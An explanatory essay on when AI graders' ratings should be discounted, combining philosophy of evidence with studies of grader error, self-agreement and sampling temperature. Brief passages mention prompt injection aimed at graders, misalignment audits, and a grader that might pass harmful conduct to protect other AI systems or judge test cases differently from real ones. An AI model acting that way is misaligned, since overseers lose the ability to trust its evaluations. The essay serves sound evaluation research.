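# When an AI grader's ratings should be discounted as unreliable evidence

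## What an AI grader's rating is and what it means to discount it

An AI grader is a language model used to score, rank or classify output, usually from another AI system. Researchers call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Its rating can be a score out of ten, a pass or a fail, a label such as "harmful", or a choice between two answers. Developers and outside testers use AI graders because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write, such as essays, summaries and medical advice, has no answer key that a simple program could check it against. They treat the ratings as evidence that a system is good, safe, or better than its predecessor.

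Discounting an AI grader's rating means giving it less weight as evidence than its face value suggests. The most extreme discount is excluding the rating, which gives it zero weight. How much to discount a rating depends on how it came about and on the kind of error the grader makes.

### How a grader works

The tester builds a grader by writing a prompt. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contains the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to judge and, optionally, a reference answer to compare it with. The grader returns a verdict and, if requested, an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

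The same criterion name can refer to different measurements. In SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, annotators rated "fluency" from 1 to 5 by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues found that later papers differed in how they asked AI graders to rate fluency. One gave no definition, another wrote its own, and a third kept the original wording but mixed in "disfluency", a speech disorder. The scales also varied, with one from 1 to 3 and another from 1 to 100.

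Most graders use one of three formats. In the simplest, the grader scores a single answer. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the grader a question and a response, and instructs it to reason step by step and then give one whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity combined. In the pairwise format, the grader sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that developers rely on pairwise choices to collect preferences for training, whereas marking schoolwork requires an absolute score. A pairwise choice doesn't show whether either answer is good, since the better of two bad answers still wins.

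The checklist format splits the judgment into separate criteria. In the version that *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies, the grader receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A program repeats this for every criterion and combines the results using weights fixed in advance. If "states the correct dose" has weight 3 and "advises seeing a doctor" has weight 1, an answer that meets only the dosage criterion gets three quarters of the available credit. Unlike a single overall verdict, the separate results show which criteria the answer failed.

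The reported number may also differ from anything the grader wrote. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to documenting AI graders, describes a pairwise set-up in which the researchers ignored the written choice. They instead converted the probabilities the model assigned to writing "1" and "2" into a graded preference.

### What people use the ratings for

The most familiar use of AI graders is in benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, calls automated grading increasingly central to how organisations compare models. It advises testers to validate automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that deciding to automate can shift a test towards what a machine can easily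 score and away from what the tester wanted to know.

In training, the rating becomes a reward, and the procedure adjusts the model to earn more of it. A mistaken pass therefore reinforces whatever produced it, whereas on a benchmark it misstates one result. One possible result of this reinforcement is prompt injection, which is text inside an answer that works as an instruction to the grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) added rules to its grading prompts to guard against this, based on patterns from its own preliminary experiments.

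Safety testers use graders to classify conduct. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the AI developer Anthropic's procedure, describes 2,300 sessions for each model tested. It reports that one model sets up simulated situations and probes the target, and a separate judge model then scores the target's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions. In the system card (the safety report) for its model Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites such an audit as evidence of "a slight regression" on misaligned behaviour. How strongly the audit supports that conclusion depends partly on how good the judge was.

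### Random error, systematic error

Suppose a grader gives an essay 6 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, with the same prompt and the same essay. That is random error, and a grader with little of it has high reliability. Suppose another grader adds a point to every long essay because it is long. That error is systematic, and it damages validity, the degree to which ratings track the quality they are supposed to measure. The length-loving grader may return exactly the same scores every day and so be perfectly reliable. Averaging many runs would help with the Monday-and-Tuesday problem and do nothing for the bias towards length. (Philosophers often use "reliable" to mean "likely to be true", which is closer to validity.)

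In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured systematic error in grading by Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each containing some of ten required claims and often a near-miss sentence in place of a missing one, so the correct verdict on every claim was known. The model then checked the answers against the list of claims. On the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, it was wrong about 4.72% of the claims, nearly always because it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Its total scores still correlated with the true totals at 0.92, so a tester who looked only at the correlation would have missed the leniency.

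How much the leniency matters depends on how the score is used. Equal leniency toward two models doesn't affect the comparison between them, but any leniency lets too many answers clear a fixed pass mark. This is why Chehbouni and colleagues argue in *LLJ Cards* that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted in a particular context. A grader validated on news summaries needs to be validated again before anyone relies on its ratings of medical advice.

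A low score on a standard coefficient of internal consistency is not in itself a reason to discount a grader, because a flawless grader could receive the same score. The coefficient measures how far the items on a checklist rank the answers in the same way. Zhu got a seemingly poor 0.522 from the grader's verdicts, but the error-free verdicts gave 0.523. In simulations, Zhu held the grader's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

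### A rating as evidence

Both kinds of error do their damage by weakening the link between the verdict and the quality of the answer, and the likelihood ratio puts a number on that link. For a pass, it is

chance of a pass if the answer is good ÷ chance of a pass if the answer is bad.

Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the answer is good: the odds before the rating, multiplied by this ratio.

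If a grader passes good answers with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 3. For a tester who starts with a 0.5 probability that the answer is good (odds of 1 to 1), a pass raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second grader passes good answers with probability 0.6 and bad ones with probability 0.5, so its ratio is 1.2, and a pass raises the same prior to only about 0.55. A pass from the second grader is therefore much weaker evidence, even though the two verdicts look identical at face value.

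The ratio depends on how often the grader passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. A grader that passes everything never fails a good answer, but its passes have a ratio of 1 and don't change the probability that an answer is good. Noise also moves the ratio toward 1. If a coin flip replaced half of the first grader's verdicts, its pass rates would become 0.7 and 0.4, and its ratio would drop from 3 to 1.75. The probability after a pass also depends on the prior. If only one answer in five is good, a pass with a ratio of 3 raises the probability that the answer is good to about 0.43, so it is still more likely to be bad.

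A fail has its own ratio, which can be much stronger or weaker than the ratio for a pass. In Zhu's data, the ratio for "this claim is present" is about 9.6 (0.999 divided by 0.104), which moves a prior of 0.5 to about 0.91. That ratio is imprecise, because Zhu's interval for the false acceptances, 5.5% to 15.5%, would put it anywhere from about 6 to 18. A verdict of "absent" is close to conclusive, because the totals imply just one wrongful rejection in the whole set, though one error is too few to fix the exact strength. A tester using this grader should discount its acceptances but discount its rejections very little.

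The ratios from repeated runs of the same grader can be multiplied only if the errors on those runs are independent. Two passes at a ratio of 3 would then make 9, but a systematic error will recur. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, made a similar point about human witnesses. Two people who say the same thing normally give better support than one, but in a community where speakers back each other up mainly when they are lying, agreement would make the claim less credible.

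### Two ways to lose a piece of evidence

The American philosopher John Pollock worked on defeasible reasons, which are good until further information defeats them. He distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. In his example of an undercutting defeater, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that red lamps are shining on it. They lose their reason to call it red but have no reason to think it is another colour, since red things also look red under red light.

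Sturgeon's polling case in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* more closely resembles AI grading. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87% answer Republican. The pollster concludes that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, but then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. The poll no longer supports the conclusion, but the pollster has learned nothing that counts against a Republican landslide.

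Suppose a grader passes a mathematical proof. A mathematician's discovery of a false step would rebut the pass, while a tester's discovery that the grader also passes the proof with its middle third deleted would undercut it. If the prior probability that the proof is correct is 0.5 and the pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, the pass raises the probability to 0.75. Complete undercutting reduces that ratio to 1, which returns the probability to 0.5. The mathematician's finding is new evidence with its own ratio, and if that ratio is 1/9, the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

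A reason to discount a rating undercuts it, which means it weakens the rating as evidence without supporting the opposite conclusion. Discounting a pass therefore doesn't show that the answer should have failed, and a developer who finds good grounds to discount an unwelcome safety rating has not shown that the model is safe. Some discoveries both undercut a rating and count against its conclusion. For example, a hidden instruction to the grader in an answer undercuts the pass the answer received, and is also some reason to think the answer is bad.

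Pollock would have objected to the arithmetic, because he denied that probabilities can measure the strength of an argument. He reasoned that 100 independent premises, each with probability 0.99, have a joint probability of only 0.37, yet an engineer will readily compute the size of a girder from 100 separate measurements. Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, replies that standard probability theory can accommodate Pollock's reasons and defeaters. Sturgeon accepts that undercutting happens but thinks Pollock misdescribed how it works. These disputes matter less for ratings than they might, because the pass rates in the likelihood ratio are frequencies that a tester can measure, and Pollock himself allowed that known frequencies justify defeasible conclusions.

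He also addressed cases where the frequencies differ within a group. If most Fs are G, that is a reason to think that this F is G. But if this F is also an H, and the rate among Fs that are H is different, the general rate no longer supports the inference. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) gives a clear example. A grader labeled whether generated medical text disclosed a patient's diagnosis, and a human annotator working blind agreed with the grader on 85% of 300 samples. But 18 of the positive verdicts in the sample cited only symptoms as evidence, and only 17% of those were correct. Anyone who knows that a verdict belongs to this group can no longer rely on the 85% figure.

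### What to discount, and how

Defeat can be partial. Pollock at first treated it as all or nothing, but by 2001 he had come to think that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still reduce its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a similar distinction, drawn by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, between facts that weaken a reason and facts that disable it altogether. A tester can likewise give a doubtful rating less weight or exclude it. If a grader is too generous by a known amount (0.46 claims per answer in Zhu's study), the tester can also correct the average score, using formulas that need a sample of gold labels, the reference verdicts that the tester treats as correct. The correction doesn't show which answers the grader overrated.

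A discount may apply to a single verdict. Zhu had to drop 30 answers because the grader's output on them did not yield ten clear verdicts. Such exclusions can change what a test covers. In this case the failures clustered, and two of the 15 questions lost all their answers.

More often, a grader is unreliable on only one kind of task. In the medical study, an annotator reviewed by hand all 1,270 positive labels that were based on symptoms alone, and the grader's other labels stayed in use. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 mistakes, so rewriting a few lines would help more than distrusting all of the grader's ratings.

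Sometimes an entire evaluation has to be discounted. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run influence campaigns, and its score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons made the score weaker evidence that the model could manipulate real people, but neither showed that the model lacked this ability.

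## The conditions philosophers set for a judgment to count as evidence

Questions of justice have no answer key, so moral philosophers check a proposed principle against people's judgments about particular cases, and they have to decide which judgments to trust. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed deciding by how a judgment was formed. He suggested excluding judgments people made when they were frightened, unsure or stood to gain, without first asking whether those judgments were true. A tester who has no gold label for an essay or a piece of medical advice could screen an AI grader's ratings in a similar way.

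### Rawls's considered judgments

In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls compared moral theory to grammar. A linguist looks for rules that reproduce a native speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed, and Rawls looked for principles that would reproduce our sense of justice. People's judgments are the data, but Rawls wanted to use only "considered judgments", the ones in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion".

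Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the verdict. He presumed that whoever makes the remaining judgments has the ability, opportunity, and desire to judge correctly, or at least no desire to get it wrong. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, condense this into four conditions: the person wants to judge correctly, is clear-headed and calm, faces no threat or temptation connected with the verdict, and is either confident or keeps to the same verdict over time. In his own passage, Rawls mentions confidence but not consistency over time, which he had required in an earlier paper.

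Rawls thought these criteria resemble those for good judgment on any subject. In a later book, he remarked that the positions of judges, umpires and referees include conditions that encourage impartiality, so their verdicts can come close to considered judgments. An AI grader holds a position of this kind, and the tester who writes the prompt controls many of the conditions.

A judgment that meets the conditions counts as evidence, but it can still be revised or rejected. The next step is to go back and forth between judgments and general principles, revising either until they agree, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He expected some considered judgments to change in this process because he accepted that distortions occur even under favourable conditions.

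### Competent judges and true judges

Rawls had been stricter in his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where he used only the verdicts of competent judges. These judges needed normal intelligence, knowledge of the world and of the facts of the case, reasonableness, and a sympathetic understanding of the conflicting interests. Reasonable people, in his sense, look for arguments on both sides and try to allow for their own biases. According to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, Rawls thought any adult with intellectual integrity and some basic education could meet this standard, and he no longer stated it explicitly from *A Theory of Justice* onwards.

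He refused to define competence by a judge's verdicts because he wanted to support principles of justice by showing that they match what competent judges decide. That argument would be circular if accepting the principles were what made a judge competent.

Even a competent judge's verdict had to meet seven requirements:

- The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
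- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and not very difficult one.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- The judge feels certain.
- The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges have by and large decided similar cases the same way at other times and places.
- The verdict does not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, since it could not then serve as an honest test of that principle.

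The stability requirement is demanding. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the opposite way, and the rest don't know what to say, Rawls would count none of their verdicts.

Almost two centuries earlier, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had drawn up a comparable list for critics of art. In *Of the Standard of Taste*, he wanted to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's even though beauty is not a quality in objects. His standard was the joint verdict of "true judges", who have five qualities: delicacy, which is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture; practice in the art; experience comparing works of different merit; freedom from prejudice; and the good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume also thought that judging well takes a calm and attentive mind, and that nobody with a fever would insist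 on their ability to judge flavours.

Hume illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume pointed out that their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but that this would have been much harder to prove. A gold label can verify an AI grader's rating as the key verified the two men's judgments, provided that the label doesn't depend on the grader's own judgment. The labels on Zhu's constructed science answers met this condition.

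Hume also allowed that two qualified critics may differ without either being at fault, because of temperament or the customs of their time and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and argues that the joint verdict is authoritative because it includes these blameless differences, not because the critics converge. On that reading, disagreement among good judges is sometimes no reason to discount any of their verdicts, whereas Rawls's 1951 paper would reject them all.

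### Weak filters and strong filters

Rechnitzer and Schmidt distinguish two ways of filtering judgments. A weak filter removes judgments that have an obvious source of error, while a strong filter admits only those we have some independent reason to believe. They class the conditions in *A Theory of Justice* as a weak filter, since a judgment gains no justification merely by passing them.

Philosophers disagree about what even a weak filter should remove. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight added tiredness, intoxication, faulty reasoning and factual error to Rawls's list of distortions. Knight later came to doubt that judgments must be free of such errors before they enter the inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the usual reason for this doubt, which is that the inquiry itself is supposed to establish which judgments are justified,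 so filtering them beforehand would prejudge the result.

In terms of the likelihood ratio, a weak filter removes a rating when the tester knows of something that would push its ratio towards 1, while a strong filter requires evidence that the ratio differs from 1. A grader that passes every answer is perfectly consistent, and nobody has given it a reason to favour anyone, so it may well get through a weak filter even though its passes are worthless as evidence. A tester would discover the problem only by checking how it grades answers known to be bad.

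In 2010 the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar objection to Rawls. A person could hold the judgment "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly" calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain, and it would then qualify as a considered judgment even though it has no credibility. They thought it could even survive reflective equilibrium, because the person could keep it and adjust every belief that conflicts with it. They argued that science does better, because someone who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies and correctly applies the best scientific methods will end up correcting them. Kelly and McGrath concluded that only judgments with some credibility of their own should enter the process, but reflective equilibrium can't explain what gives a judgment that credibility.

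Rechnitzer and Schmidt reply that revision is much harder to survive than this suggests. A believer in random killing would have to answer objections with widely supported premises, such as those based on human rights and the Golden Rule, and would need at least one supporting argument with credible premises. They concede that they can't prove the judgment would fail. If it did survive, they say, the believer would by then be able to explain why it had wrongly seemed absurd.

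Rechnitzer and Schmidt also reject the weak filter, arguing that it excludes valuable judgments. Someone who says "I am being treated unfairly here" has an interest in the matter, but the judgment may be true and important. Anger can draw attention to an injustice that a calm person overlooks. When most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, someone who disagreed may well have done so hesitantly. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would let all these judgments in and consider the self-interest, anger or doubt involved when deciding which to keep. They leave open whether a filter might be a useful shortcut when time is very short.

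Kelly and McGrath complained that Rawls's conditions exclude too much. A person of colour, for example, has a strong interest in its being true that nobody should receive less consideration for being a person of colour, but is also thoroughly justified in believing it. Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, replies on Rawls's behalf that the person could set that judgment aside and rely on others in which they have less of a stake, such as that a university was wrong to fire someone for their height, weight or tattoo. Principles that account for those judgments would also forbid discrimination by skin colour. Edward admits that this may not be enough for groups that have long been targets of prejudice, who may need explicit protection.

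Knight uses a small example to show how much counting only confident judgments can distort the evidence. Two principles, P and Q, give opposing verdicts on the same ten cases. A person leans weakly towards P's verdict in nine cases and is completely confident of Q's verdict in the tenth. If only confident judgments count, the nine that favour P are discarded and only the one that favours Q remains. Knight accepts that one very firm conviction might outweigh many faint ones, but he objects that this rule prevents anyone from weighing them.

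Ratings behave in the same way if their errors are independent. A single pass with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 is very weak evidence, but passes from nine graders, each with that ratio, have a combined ratio of about 5.2, which is stronger evidence than one pass with a ratio of 3. A tester who excluded every weak rating would lose that combined evidence, though the loss would be much smaller if the nine graders shared the same bias.

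Both sides of this debate rely on features of moral inquiry that AI grading often lacks. Rechnitzer and Schmidt can admit doubtful judgments because later reflection may reject them. A benchmark that simply averages its ratings has no such stage, and neither does a training procedure that turns every rating into a reward, so a doubtful rating gets full weight unless the tester deliberately reduces it. Kelly and McGrath's demand for independent credentials is hard to satisfy in ethics, where nobody can check a judgment against an independently known answer. A tester often can, by running the grader on answers whose quality is already settled. A strong filter is therefore more practical for AI graders than for moral judgments, at least on tasks with trustworthy gold labels. On tasks without them, testers face much the same difficulty as moral philosophers.

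### What the conditions could mean for a language model

Rawls, Hume and their critics wrote about people, so applying their conditions to a language model requires interpretation. One reasonable approach is to keep the purpose of each condition and look for a test that serves it. For example, Rawls excluded frightened judges because fear leads people to judge badly. An observer usually has to infer this kind of distortion in a person from the circumstances, but a tester can check for it in a model by presenting the same case in two separate sessions, with one circumstance changed, and comparing the verdicts.

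Experiments could also settle some disputes about which conditions are favourable. Edward objects in *Three assumptions of Rawlsian reflective equilibrium* that Rawls assumed people agree on these conditions, when a mystic, for example, may trust insights from a state of mind that others consider unreliable. If two testers disagree about whether a grader should reason at length before its verdict, they can try both methods on answers with gold labels.

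**Steadiness** is the condition that corresponds most clearly to something a tester can observe. Rawls's stability requirement covers several things that can be measured separately: whether a grader repeats its verdict on the same case, whether it gives the same verdict on cases that share the relevant facts, and whether other competent graders agree. A tester can easily produce a case with the same relevant facts by rewording a question or swapping the order of two answers. Philosophers dispute how much instability of this kind should count against a judgment. Exact repetition is the least informative measure, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a tester who turns the randomness down will get much the same verdict every time. A person who gives the same verdict a month later probably has a settled view, but a model may repeat its verdict only because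 of this setting.

**Competence** can also be tested, and the best test is to compare the grader's verdicts with the right answers. Rawls ruled this test out for moral judges because he worried it would be circular, but it isn't circular if the right answers have an independent source. Hume's account of delicacy suggests which items to use. He thought a palate should be tested with small ingredients in a mixture rather than strong flavours. By the same reasoning, telling an excellent essay from gibberish is very little evidence of a grader's competence. Zhu's near-miss sentences tested for something closer to delicacy.

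Other parts of competence are harder to apply to an AI grader. Outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to judge how much practice it has had, though a tester can supply some comparison by including examples of good and bad answers in the prompt. Rawls also wanted judges to know the competing interests from their own lives where possible, and otherwise through imagination. A language model has no human life to draw on, and its verdicts and explanations are only indirect evidence of whether it appreciates what matters to the people concerned.

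Two of Rawls's 1951 requirements depend more on how the grader is set up than on the model. Anyone who reads the prompt can check whether the grader had the relevant facts and the case for each side. Because Rawls excludes judgments made by consciously applying principles, a checklist grader's ratings may show that an answer meets the checklist, but they are no evidence that the checklist describes a good answer.

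A tester can assess a grader's **impartiality** by checking whether its verdict changes with what is at stake. The tester could present the same answer with and without a warning that a fail will cause the system that wrote it to be shut down, or attribute the answer first to the grader itself and then to a rival. The tester doesn't have to decide whether a model has interests, because a shift in the verdict is a distortion whatever its cause. Experiments are needed to determine how much graders' verdicts actually shift.

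A grader's stake in the outcome is, by itself, a weaker reason to discount its rating. Edward describes a hostess who cuts a cake knowing that she will get the last piece. She cuts equal slices, which is the fair result, because she is thinking mainly of herself. A stake is a good reason to test for distortion, but it doesn't prove that the rating is wrong or even biased.

**Confidence** has a partial counterpart in AI graders. A model can output a confidence level, and some set-ups expose the probabilities it assigns to each possible verdict, as in the pairwise example from *LLJ Cards*. Rawls meant a feeling, which he called certitude and distinguished from the support that evidence gives a proposition. Nobody knows how to establish whether a model has that feeling, but a tester with gold labels can check whether its stated confidence tracks its accuracy. The figures are useful as weights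 if verdicts given at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time and those at 60% about 60% of the time, but they can't help separate good verdicts from bad ones if both groups are right equally often. Even when the figures are useful, Knight's example is a reason to give the less confident verdicts less weight rather than discard them.

**Calm** has no clear counterpart in an AI grader. A tester could surround an item with threats or urgent language and see whether the rating changes, but that measures sensitivity to irrelevant text, which a model might show without anything resembling fear. The condition is doubtful even for people. Edward describes someone who hears a strong argument for a course of action from a very skilled arguer, feels uneasy and declines. That unease might be mistaken, but it might also contain moral information that the person would have missed if calmer. Testers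 therefore lose little by testing directly whether emotional wording changes the verdict, instead of asking whether the grader is calm.

**The wish to be right** is the hardest condition to apply. Rawls presumed that people have it, or at least that they have no wish to be wrong. A model that tends to give whatever verdict the prompt seems to invite could be accurate on most ordinary items, where its ratings would look the same as those of a model that aimed at the truth. The weaker condition, having no wish to be wrong, matters most when a grader checks other AI systems for misconduct, since a grader that wanted to protect those systems could pass conduct it recognised as harmful. A tester can measure a grader's error rate on cases with gold labels without knowing its aims, which offers some protection. But that error rate supports trust in later ratings only if the grader treats test cases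 the same way as real ones.

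## Different verdicts on the same case and on similar cases

Rawls wanted competent judges to decide similar cases the same way, and this applies most clearly to identical cases. When a tester sends a grader the same prompt and answer twice, nothing has changed that could justify a different verdict. If the two verdicts differ and only one can be right, the tester knows that the grader has made a mistake, even without a gold label. Similar cases provide the same sort of evidence if the tester can show that they don't differ in any way that should affect the verdict.

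### Why a grader gives two verdicts on one input

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores matter:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score ÷ temperature)

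Suppose a grader is choosing between the verdicts "A" and "B", and the score for "A" is 1 higher. At temperature 1 it writes "A" about 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 88%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score. A grader that reasons before its verdict makes hundreds of these picks, and one of them may determine whether it detects a mistake in the answer.

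In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean scores still ranked the responses equally well at every temperature, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended ranking. That ranking was fairly easy because the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement).

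Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its prompts ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. The outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. These were general outputs rather than ratings, and one changed character counted as a mismatch, so verdicts would probably match more often. According to the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), outputs can vary because servers process requests from many users in batches, whose size depends on the load. Batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it goes, the totals can differ slightly. If two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one the model picks.

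Over longer periods, the model itself may change. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI graders mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that made either switch between two years would see average scores shift even if its students' writing had not changed. Sunkavalli estimates that regrading the same 20 essays after each update would detect four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

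### Measuring self-agreement

The simplest measure of self-agreement is the share of runs that return the most common verdict. If a grader prefers answer A in 43 of 50 runs and answer B in seven, its self-agreement is 86%, and the remaining 14% is the minority share. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls the minority share a "flip rate", but the chance that two runs will disagree is higher, at 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%.

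Raw agreement can also look impressive when it means little. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

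In the example, observed disagreement is 10% and chance disagreement is 9.5%, so alpha is about −0.05. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and researchers conventionally look for at least 0.8.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available models three times on the same items, with the same prompts and settings. One task used two-turn conversations from MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbots or calls a tie. Alpha across the three runs was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. Verdicts were more consistent across runs when the models judged whether a summary was factually faithful to its source, with alphas of 0.326, 0.628 and 0.788 in the same order. In early tests, using up to ten runs made no significant difference to these figures.

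A low alpha doesn't always mean a grader is noisy. If nearly every item deserves the same rating, chance agreement is high, and a few stray verdicts are enough to lower alpha. This may partly explain why Haldar and Hockenmaier found very low self-agreement on the fluency of the SummEval summaries. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, point out that these summaries are almost uniformly fluent, which leaves a grader little to distinguish. Zhu's flawless verdicts scored poorly on internal consistency for a similar reason.

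Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a fixed pair of answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per model at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the grader's most common verdict, which gives a self-agreement of about 86%. The median share was lower, at 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each grader had eight questions where the share was above 20%. The highest share was 56%, which was possible only because the graders could also declare a tie.

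Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the graders scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so instability on a more varied set would probably be lower. Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so the 50 inputs were not quite identical. A grader that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time if the order were fixed, but with shuffling its verdicts would split roughly in half. At temperature 0, the average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining instability to variation on the servers, but if the shuffling continued at temperature 0, sensitivity to order could explain some of it.

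### What repetition can fix

If a grader's verdicts vary from run to run, the obvious remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a grader is right about a particular answer on 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. In three runs, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

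Suppose the same grader favours long answers, and one long answer is wrong. If this bias misleads it on 70% of runs, it judges the answer correctly on only 30%. The majority verdict of three runs is then correct with probability 0.216, which is worse than a single run.

| Number of runs | Chance the majority is right, if each run is right 80% of the time | Chance the majority is right, if each run is right 30% of the time |
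|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% |

As a grader is run more times on the same answer, the majority verdict becomes more likely to be the one the grader tends to give, whether or not it is correct. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of answers on which the grader is right more than half the time. The remaining errors look more trustworthy because they come with a large, consistent majority.

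Averaging scores has the same limit. If the grader's bias on an answer is b, the standard deviation of its repeated scores is s and the tester averages k independent runs, then

expected squared error = b² + s²/k

In Yagubyan's data, s was about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If a grader with that s also overrated an answer by one point on average, using the mean of nine runs instead of a single run would reduce its typical error (the square root of the expression) from 1.17 points to 1.02.

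Repeating a grading and combining the results helps when random error is large. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), combining eight gradings raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at temperature 1. The gain was smaller at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%, because there was less random error to cancel. Haldar and Hockenmaier found modest gains from taking the majority of three gradings on their factual-consistency task. Accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3.

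They also conclude that switching off random sampling harms accuracy, but their evidence is weak. Without sampling, the three models scored 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%, which is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points below their average single runs. None of these gaps is larger than the standard deviation between runs of the same model. A tester who switches sampling off probably loses little accuracy compared with a single ordinary run, but does lose the benefit of a vote across several runs.

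The number of trials needed for a stable majority verdict depends on the item. Yagubyan used the majority verdict over all 50 trials as a reference and calculated how often the majority from fewer trials would match it. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, and about three trials were enough for 90%. Reaching 95% took 11 trials on average. The 15 least stable items needed 15 trials to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. A tester could therefore run a few trials on every item and add more only where the first verdicts disagree.

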